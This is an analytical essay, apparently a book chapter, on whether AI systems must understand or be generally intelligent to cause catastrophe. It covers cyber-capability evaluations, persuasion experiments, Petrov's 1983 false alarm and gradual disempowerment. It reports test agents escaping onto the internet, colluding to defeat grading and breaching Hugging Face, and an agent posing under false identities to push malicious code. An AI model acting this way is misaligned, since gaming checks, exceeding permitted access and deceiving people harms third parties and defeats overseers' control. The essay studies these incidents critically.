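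In *Beyond Competence*, Iashvili (2024) accepts that language models don't understand and finds this alarming. He says they have competence without comprehension, so they can't doubt themselves, and anyone who gets past their filters can use them for anything. His example is Google's Gemini, which reportedly answered that misgendering Caitlyn Jenner was never acceptable, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. He imagines a similar system connected to nuclear weapons.

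Iashvili's example is weaker than he thinks. A model might give that answer because its developers trained it too rigidly on one topic, whatever it understood about nuclear war. Zhao's experiments also suggest that better comprehension alone wouldn't protect people, since the tested models could recognise harm and still go along with it. But he is right that a system with this fault would be dangerous if someone gave it control of weapons.

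A sceptic could answer that both halves of the dilemma use the wrong kind of understanding. Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, argues that to mean something is to intend it, and that intentions come from feelings. On this view, language models have no feelings, so they mean nothing by what they say, and whatever drives them comes from the people who prompt them. Even if this is true, it offers little comfort, because code written by a model can delete a database whether or not the model means anything by it. Bennett also says that people can find a model's output useful even if the model meant nothing by it.

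A better answer is that functional understanding comes in degrees. The sceptic can grant that models have enough of it for familiar tasks and some harmful ones, but argue that causing a catastrophe would require much more. Determined opponents would obstruct the machine at every stage, so it would need a world model that stayed accurate when they changed the situation. On this view, today's models resemble the taxi model, which could find its way across New York but failed when it was diverted.

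This avoids the dilemma, because a model can have some understanding and still have too little. But most of the original requirement is lost without the claim that machines lack understanding in principle, and the weaker version does not rule out harms that need only a little understanding, such as a deleted database. It also relies on evidence that could change as models improve. The model trained on random wandering already handled detours better than the one trained on efficient routes, and a large model with internet access could look up which roads were closed.

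## Agents that plan, check their progress and persuade people

Someone who accepts that language models understand a little can still argue that a dangerous machine would need to understand much more. Walid Saba held that such a machine must know when it has achieved a subgoal, and Rodney Brooks held that it must understand people well enough to outwit them. Experiments published in 2026 are relevant to both claims, as are two incidents from July of that year in which agents acted against real people and organisations when they should have been solving test problems.

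### How an agent checks its own work

To turn a language model into an agent, developers write a program around it that works like this:

1. The program gives the model a goal and describes the tools it can use, such as a command line.
2. The model writes a plan and chooses an action.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program adds the result to the text that the model reads.
5. The model compares the result with what it expected, then keeps the plan or revises it.

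The program prompts the model for further actions until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a calendar app that crashes every February. The agent runs the app, reads the error message, changes a line of code and runs the app again. If the same message comes back, the agent tries something else. The error message guides the agent's next action much as a temperature reading guides a thermostat, except that no engineer decided in advance what each message would mean or what to do about it.

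Saba was right that checking matters. Suppose a plan has 32 steps and each works 95 per cent of the time. An agent that never notices a failure will complete the plan in about 19 per cent of attempts. If it notices half its failures and retries those steps once, it will finish about 43 per cent of the time, and if it notices all of them, about 92 per cent. An agent can therefore be better or worse at knowing whether a step has worked, and noticing even half its failures more than doubles its chance of completing the plan.

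### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An agent starts with access to the network and must extract sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

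In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

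If all the steps were equally hard and the agent could never recover from a mistake, it would have to get each step right about 96 per cent of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish six. An agent that couldn't tell whether a password worked could hardly do that. Premise 5 of Saba's argument, that language models cannot decide what is true, is therefore false in the sense he needs. But checking is easy on a computer network, which either accepts a password or refuses it, so the result doesn't show that the same model could tell whether a rumour was true.

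Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing agents against active defenders.

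Reliability over longer periods is also uncertain. AISI has a separate set of shorter security tasks, the longest of which would take an expert about 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on the longest tasks that we can't tell from the results how sharply either model's reliability would fall on even longer ones. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody has shown an agent carrying out a plan over weeks while people try to stop it.

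### What OpenAI's agents were allowed to do

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got in any other way. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw.

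According to the technical report that OpenAI published that August, the agents worked on isolated computers with a command line and could install software from an internal store. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them. It had not given the agents access to the public internet or a way to contact one another, or authorised them to enter anyone else's systems.

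The agents got onto the internet and contacted one another anyway. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. Unlike Jason Lemkin's coding agent, which did its damage with access he had given it, these agents obtained much of their access themselves.

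### What the agents were trying to find out

OpenAI invited three AI safety researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

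Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the specified flaw. Much of their cooperation over the following days went into getting past this check. They tried to swap the target software for a version that could be exploited as instructed, alter the records, and interfere with the grading.

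One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting one another's work. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the task but might produce information for the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

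According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem mainly to have wanted records of other agents' runs, which might contain clues to how the scoring program worked. Stolen answers would have been of little use, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Early reports, however, said that the agents had broken in to steal answers, and OpenAI's report also says they inferred that solutions might be stored there.

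The attack is awkward for Saba because the agents tracked the truth well in some respects and badly in others. They checked their method of producing flags against a real flag and found that it worked. When one agent discovered a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data they shouldn't, another reproduced the result and posted it before hundreds more joined in. Yet the agents spent days trying to defeat a check on their records that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never implemented. If so, they could have cheated successfully with the flags they had on the first day. Coordinating the attack required some grasp of what was true, but the agents would have had no reason to attempt it if they had known how the scoring worked.

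### Human error and unreliable agents

Sceptics can attribute much of this to how people set up the test. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and removed the usual filters. It also missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool led staff to agents that were using the software store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, staff shut down the store after finding that agents had taken it over, but OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. It didn't notice the new activity until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

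The agents may also have picked up some of these habits in training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were already using an unintended message board, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Fortune (2026) gives the least alarming account, in which the agents were just completing a task and may not have considered it cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

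These points explain why the agents had the opportunity to attack and a reason to look for shortcuts, but not why they went ahead after recognising that the attack was wrong. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because it might help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack quickly took part. Fortune's suggestion that they may not have thought of it as cheating is hard to reconcile with their written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

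The agents also weren't very good at what they were trying to do, which is another reason for scepticism. By July 13 they still had no general way to fool the scoring program, and several had crashed their own machines while trying. The investigators' own AI tools made mistakes too. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them about an attack in which its own copies had taken part, which makes their findings about the agents' motives less certain.

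But unreliable agents can still do a lot of damage when there are many of them and they share what they find. If each of 700 agents independently had a one per cent chance of finding a way in, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 99.9 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. Still, in the attack, a few agents made the important discoveries and the others used them.

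The agents also had little need to outwit anyone at OpenAI, because the people who might have stopped them either weren't watching or didn't recognise the significance of what they saw. Brooks assumed that people would be resisting a malevolent machine, so it would have to be cleverer than they were. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on July 13, but nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the agents between July 8, when they set up the message board, and July 19.

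### Arguing with champion debaters

Researchers can directly test how much a machine must understand about people to influence them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, and published their plans for each before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal for the UK on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

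The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points, compared with the control group | How much further the AI moved people |
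|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. No individual persuader in these debates had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

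In the fourth experiment, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Another part of the study suggests that the AI persuaded more people than the debaters because it wrote more and faster, not because it understood people better. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and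 AI groups, the more such claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. So a machine can influence people without deep insight into them if it can produce plausible material faster than anyone can check it. This makes Brooks's requirement less reassuring. However, the models still needed a good deal of functional understanding to choose relevant arguments and answer objections, since even at human speed they did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

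The effects were also fairly short-lived. In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers with little reason to resist. Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is much easier than getting past someone who suspects an attack, and the harder task is closer to what Brooks meant by outwitting people.

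### A maintainer who refused

An agent tried to do that in late July 2026, during another of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had set seven models to attack two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. This time AISI let the agents use the internet, to give them the same resources as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

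In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent needed a person's approval.

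The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and contacted real people under false names. After somebody publicly warned that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the two wouldn't look coordinated. Willison (2026), a software developer's commentary on the incident, reproduces part of AISI's technical report.

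The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real harm. The attempt still required the kind of ability Brooks had in mind. The agent had to predict that people would trust an endorsement more if it seemed independent and become suspicious if it arrived too soon, so it had a working model of what other people would believe and why. Its model of other people wasn't good enough to deceive the maintainer, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

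The agent had apparently also made the more basic mistake of choosing the wrong target, because the project had nothing to do with the test. It could predict how a reviewer's comment would look to a maintainer, but it had not worked out that neither the maintainer nor the project was part of its task. As at OpenAI, a false belief about the test led an agent to use its abilities on someone who had no connection with the test.

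Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI agrees that its choices contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's intended limits. But AISI says that agents sometimes exceeded those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The great majority of runs went as intended, so the incident is evidence of what such an agent can do under permissive conditions, but doesn't show how often an agent would do it in ordinary use.

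### Did the agents mean it?

All of this behaviour required functional understanding. The agents had to track what they had achieved, notice when something had failed, and predict how people and other agents would respond. This meets Saba's requirement if "know" means "detect", and it partly meets Brooks's.

Saba could reply that the agents still had no beliefs or intentions, and nothing in the investigations refutes him. When one of OpenAI's agents discovered the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A model trained on the writing of a great many excited people might produce those words whether or not it felt anything, just as Searle could produce Chinese sentences without understanding them. The agents' written reasoning is useful for predicting what they will do next, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they had any conscious experience.

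For the same reason, the evidence doesn't show whether Mythos 5 really tried to deceive the maintainer. Searle would say it didn't and Dennett would say it did, but they could agree about everything the agent wrote and did, and about how the maintainer should have responded.

Apart from any question about consciousness, AISI can't yet say when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it took the people it contacted to be part of a fictional exercise. If it thought they were fictional, even someone who credits it with intentions would have to say that it didn't intend to harm a real person. Similarly, an actor who fires a gun he believes is loaded with blanks doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but he may kill someone if the rounds are live.

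## Whether a catastrophe requires general intelligence

Most of the harms described so far ended because somebody stopped them. Knight Capital's staff halted the unwanted trades, the Australian government stopped averaging incomes, and Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. So someone might accept that narrow systems harm people and still think that only a general intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning enormous harm that people can neither stop nor repair.

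### The case for generality

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". He excluded chess programs, however strong, because they can only play chess. He feared that a superintelligent machine would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. He didn't think a machine would need every skill at first, because one that was good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the rest.

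The case for requiring generality runs as follows:

1. Once people notice that a narrow system is doing harm, they can switch it off or work around it.
2. The harm will therefore last only if the system can overcome whatever people try.
3. People can try things that have nothing to do with the system's task.
4. A system that is competent in only one kind of task cannot respond to those.
5. So only a system that adapts across many domains can cause lasting harm that people cannot correct.

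Suppose a program that controls a city's traffic lights begins to cause crashes. Police officers can stand in the junctions and direct drivers while an engineer cuts the power. The program can only change the lights, so it can't stop the officers or the engineer.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned how much intelligence has to do with power. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they reward clever strategy, while real power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get others to cooperate. An American president, for example, gets his power from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, however good or bad he is at planning.

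A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, argued that breadth of intelligence matters. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at understanding how society works, and a president may not know enough physics to see what he could do with the labour he commands. The reader added that machines have long been able to move things but have lacked the intelligence to model the world, and that systems that acquire it will gradually gain more direct control, "so long as they are created and given the opportunity". With that condition, the reader concedes much of Patel's point, since somebody has to give them the opportunity.

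*Keep The Future Human*, a proposal for developing AI under human control, bases its practical advice on a similar view. It recommends that companies keep building AI tools but that the route to general intelligence be closed. Developers could combine several components, none of them close to general intelligence, into a larger system that people can monitor and understand. But the combined system would be general even though its parts are narrow, so safety would depend on people's control over the whole system.

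Academics writing on the subject often assume that a catastrophe would require a humanlike machine. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many defined the technology by comparing it with people, or tied loss of control to consciousness or sentience. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They urge researchers to study how institutions embed AI in society. Their review left out books and blog posts, where much of this debate takes place, so its findings don't necessarily apply to Bostrom or his critics.

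Premise 1 assumes that people have time to act, that switching the system off would end the harm, and that they can manage without it.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The system used satellites to look for the glow of rocket engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker that received its reports, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

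Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the system, which was new. Ground radar also showed no missiles. He later said he hadn't been certain. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as launches.

If the system had held launch authority, the outcome would have depended on the rule its engineers gave it. Under a rule to fire whenever the satellites reported an attack with high confidence, Soviet missiles could have left their silos within minutes, with no way to recall them. American sensors would then have detected a real attack, and the United States would probably have retaliated. Requiring confirmation from radar as well would have prevented the launch, so a great deal would have depended on a second sensor, as with the Boeing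 737 MAX.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and a mistaken report from him might not have started a war. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and their radar would have shown no missiles. A system with launch authority would have removed those checks.

No country has fired nuclear missiles at the United States or the Soviet Union, so every report of such an attack has been false. If an automatic system had a 1 per cent chance each year of firing on a false alarm, the chance that it would do so within 40 years would be about 33 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance each year, it would be about 87 per cent.

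The early-warning system was extremely narrow. It had no representation of a war, a government or a city, and it couldn't have resisted anyone who tried to switch it off. If it had been given launch authority, that wouldn't have mattered, because it would have made an irreversible launch before anyone had time to object. Premise 1 is therefore false for systems that can do enormous damage in one quick act.

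A defender of the case could answer that the Soviet Union had spent decades building the missiles, and that a narrow system can destroy cities only if people hand it an arsenal. That is true, and it makes the authority people give a system the deciding factor. Bostrom was also concerned with a more permanent catastrophe. The survivors of a nuclear war could dismantle the system that started it and try to rebuild, whereas people who had lost control to a superintelligent machine could not. "Uncorrectable" can mean that nobody can undo the damage, or that nobody can prevent more of it. The 1983 case shows only that a narrow system could do damage of the first kind.

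Petrov's case also shows what human understanding can contribute. His best reason for doubt was his idea of how a government would start a nuclear war, which was outside the system's task. A crude rule to ignore reports of fewer than ten missiles would have led to the same decision that night, but it would also have missed a small attack aimed at the Soviet leadership.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision itself. Russia was not a party to either statement, and neither includes a way for other countries to check compliance.

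The difference in wording matters because a president may make the final decision and still depend entirely on software to tell him whether missiles are coming, as the Patriot crew did when they fired on the Tornado. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it in practice have already lost it. The American, British and French promise at least covers the information that leads to a decision.

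### A drug-discovery model and the people who use it

A narrow system can also contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone who wants to cause one. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, who worked at a small American drug-discovery company, and three colleagues reported that they had used the company's model for finding medicines to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

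Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, the experiment therefore showed how easily people can redirect such a model, but not whether the molecules are as poisonous as predicted. Urbina and colleagues published the experiment as a warning. They concluded that designing dangerous molecules on a computer took little time or effort, and that people in their field, themselves included, had given too little thought to misuse.

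The model did not understand what poison does to people. The researchers supplied the purpose, and somebody who meant harm would have had to do everything else, from finding out which predictions were correct to avoiding arrest and changing plans if the police got in the way. Premise 4 is true of the model but not of a person using it, who can respond to almost anything. Switching off the model also achieves little once somebody has a copy of the list.

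This doesn't show that the model brings a catastrophe much closer. A list of 40,000 candidates is little use to someone who can't carry out the later steps, and someone who can may not need it. A more general system might matter more, because it could give advice at every stage.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public test of such help comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors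 didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers made assumptions about this number to decide how many participants they needed, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted it.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
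| Panel's prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Language models therefore gave no detectable advantage on the main measure, but they may have helped with parts of the work. The group that had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without. The group with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked.

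Models often gave wrong answers when a task required detailed analysis of genetic sequences, and novices may not know enough to notice. Participants with and without access to language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, those with access came to think less of the models, while those without it became more convinced that the models would have helped.

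These results don't rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a moderate hindrance and a considerable help.

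The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Most were undergraduates with four hours of training in using language models. The models are now more than a year old, and the researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence against the assumption that a model which scores well on biology questions will make a novice competent in the laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence about experts or newer models.

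A small improvement at every stage of a project can raise its chance of success more than a large improvement at one stage. Suppose a difficult project has five independent stages, and a beginner has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each. The project succeeds about 3 times in 10,000. A narrow tool that makes one stage certain raises that to 16 in 10,000. A general adviser that makes every stage 1.42 times as likely to succeed raises it to about 18 in 10,000. The project still nearly always fails in both cases.

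### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for focusing less on how capable AI systems become. It separates capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People worry that as AI systems grow more capable they will gain more and more power, and that this will lead to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they think people can stop it from turning into dangerous power.

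Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with what they call the superintelligence view. Its supporters doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable machine, so they focus on aligning it, or making it act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in limits outside the machine. Engineers can give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically, a safeguard Knight Capital lacked.

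The later piece *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that such limits will hold even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, because better design doesn't remove obstacles external to the system. This directly contradicts Bostrom, who expected a machine that improved itself to become good at removing obstacles.

They also argue that markets reward caution. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise closed, while Waymo, the most careful of the companies they compare, now leads the field. They think regulation can handle industries where the harm from unsafe companies' accidents falls on other people. Their analysis explicitly excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover early-warning systems. Petrov's bunker is still a good example of the kind of external limit they recommend.

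Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't quite test this. The AI in those experiments raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that small donations are weak evidence, because people often give voluntarily.

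Those experiments fit less well with the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve in persuasion, and that a machine's speed is irrelevant in most areas. In the policy debates, the AI beat coached champions largely by writing more, and faster. The writer Scott Alexander objects more generally that no evolutionary pressure pushed human skills like forecasting to their limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people owe their abilities to their tools, so better AI will also make people better, but the champions in the debates still lost after being coached.

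Other critics question the comparison with earlier technology. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with what came before. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, points out that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and raises the question of what people will do if machines take over mental work too.

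I think the more serious problem is that external limits have to withstand the system they limit. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the public internet, and they got onto it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the company ignored its own warnings and that better security would have held. But the limits have to become stronger as systems become more capable, so capability still matters. It also matters whether people want to keep the limits.

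### Handing over authority piece by piece

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of people giving up control voluntarily. It describes how humanity might permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any machine plotting to take it.

They first explain why these institutions serve people, however imperfectly. People vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and institutions also need them. Wages account for about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers do around 70 per cent of the spending, so businesses depend on people to make and buy things. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to keep their subjects alive and reasonably cooperative.

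If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need for human workers disappears. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, so managers hand over purchasing to AI, then hiring, then investment. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and people have less to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that profit from the change can spend money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation.

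Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use.

Premise 1 fails here for a different reason than in 1983. Suppose a hospital lets software schedule its operations, order its drugs and assign its nurses, and over ten years it loses every employee who knew how to do this work. The managers can still switch the software off, but then nobody will know which patients to operate on the next morning. The software doesn't need to be able to resist being shut down, because the hospital can no longer run without it.

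*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single cause and many AI systems involved, whose competence can vary. Generality still matters. Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier machines automated particular tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all intellectual work. For people to become unnecessary, machines must collectively be able to do almost everything. A single general system could do that, but so could thousands of narrow ones between them.

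Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks a steady slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition is implausible, because people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. California's suspension of Cruise's permits is a small example of the kind of resistance he expects.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might fail, since each institution they turned to for help would be under pressure from the others. But they give little reason to think that this pressure would always be strong enough to stop them. A strike works only while the employer can't replace the strikers, so opposition is most likely to succeed early, when the harm is least obvious.

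Jedlička adds that the expectation of superintelligent AI could cause severe disruption, much as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. If one country attacked another because it believed its rival was about to build such a machine, widespread belief in general intelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if no machine had it.

Even if machines gained power, people would not necessarily lose it. Bales says in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that writers on AI takeover have concentrated on whether machines might seize power and neglected whether people would lose theirs as a result. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that people would lose power if machines gained it gradually, since people have influence largely because others need their work. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work but keep considerable political influence because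 they can vote, although their governments still depend on other people's labour.

### What generality adds

A general system can affect more of the world than a narrow one. Urbina's model could contribute to one step of a long process, while a general system can contribute to every step and apply what it learns in one step to the next. It can also use more actuators, such as an email account that would be useless to a traffic-light program.

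General intelligence also helps a system adapt when people resist. Suppose people try ten measures against a harmful system, one after another, and each has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a system that can't respond. Such a system has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten. A system that finds a way past nine in ten of the measures that would otherwise have worked has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, and about a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten. The ability to adapt matters most if the system also has a reason to avoid being shut down. It matters less if people start by cutting the power to the only computer running the system, because the system can't respond once it is off.

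Finally, people tend to trust capable systems with more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to limit what they entrust to AI, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push businesses to entrust more to it. Both can be right, because the first argument is about systems that visibly fail and the second is about systems that work well. Uber's software failed in public, and the failure hurt the company. A manager has no such reason to keep checking a purchasing program that saves money every month.

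Making a system more reliable can therefore increase the total danger. If a new system makes a tenth as many serious mistakes per decision as the old one, but people let it make a hundred times as many decisions, there will be ten times as many serious mistakes. Greater reliability can also make a single important decision more dangerous, because people may stop checking the system. A better early-warning system might have recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983 and raised no alarm. But after 30 years without an error, its officers would have had no practice in doubting it, and someone in the defence ministry might have questioned whether they were still needed.
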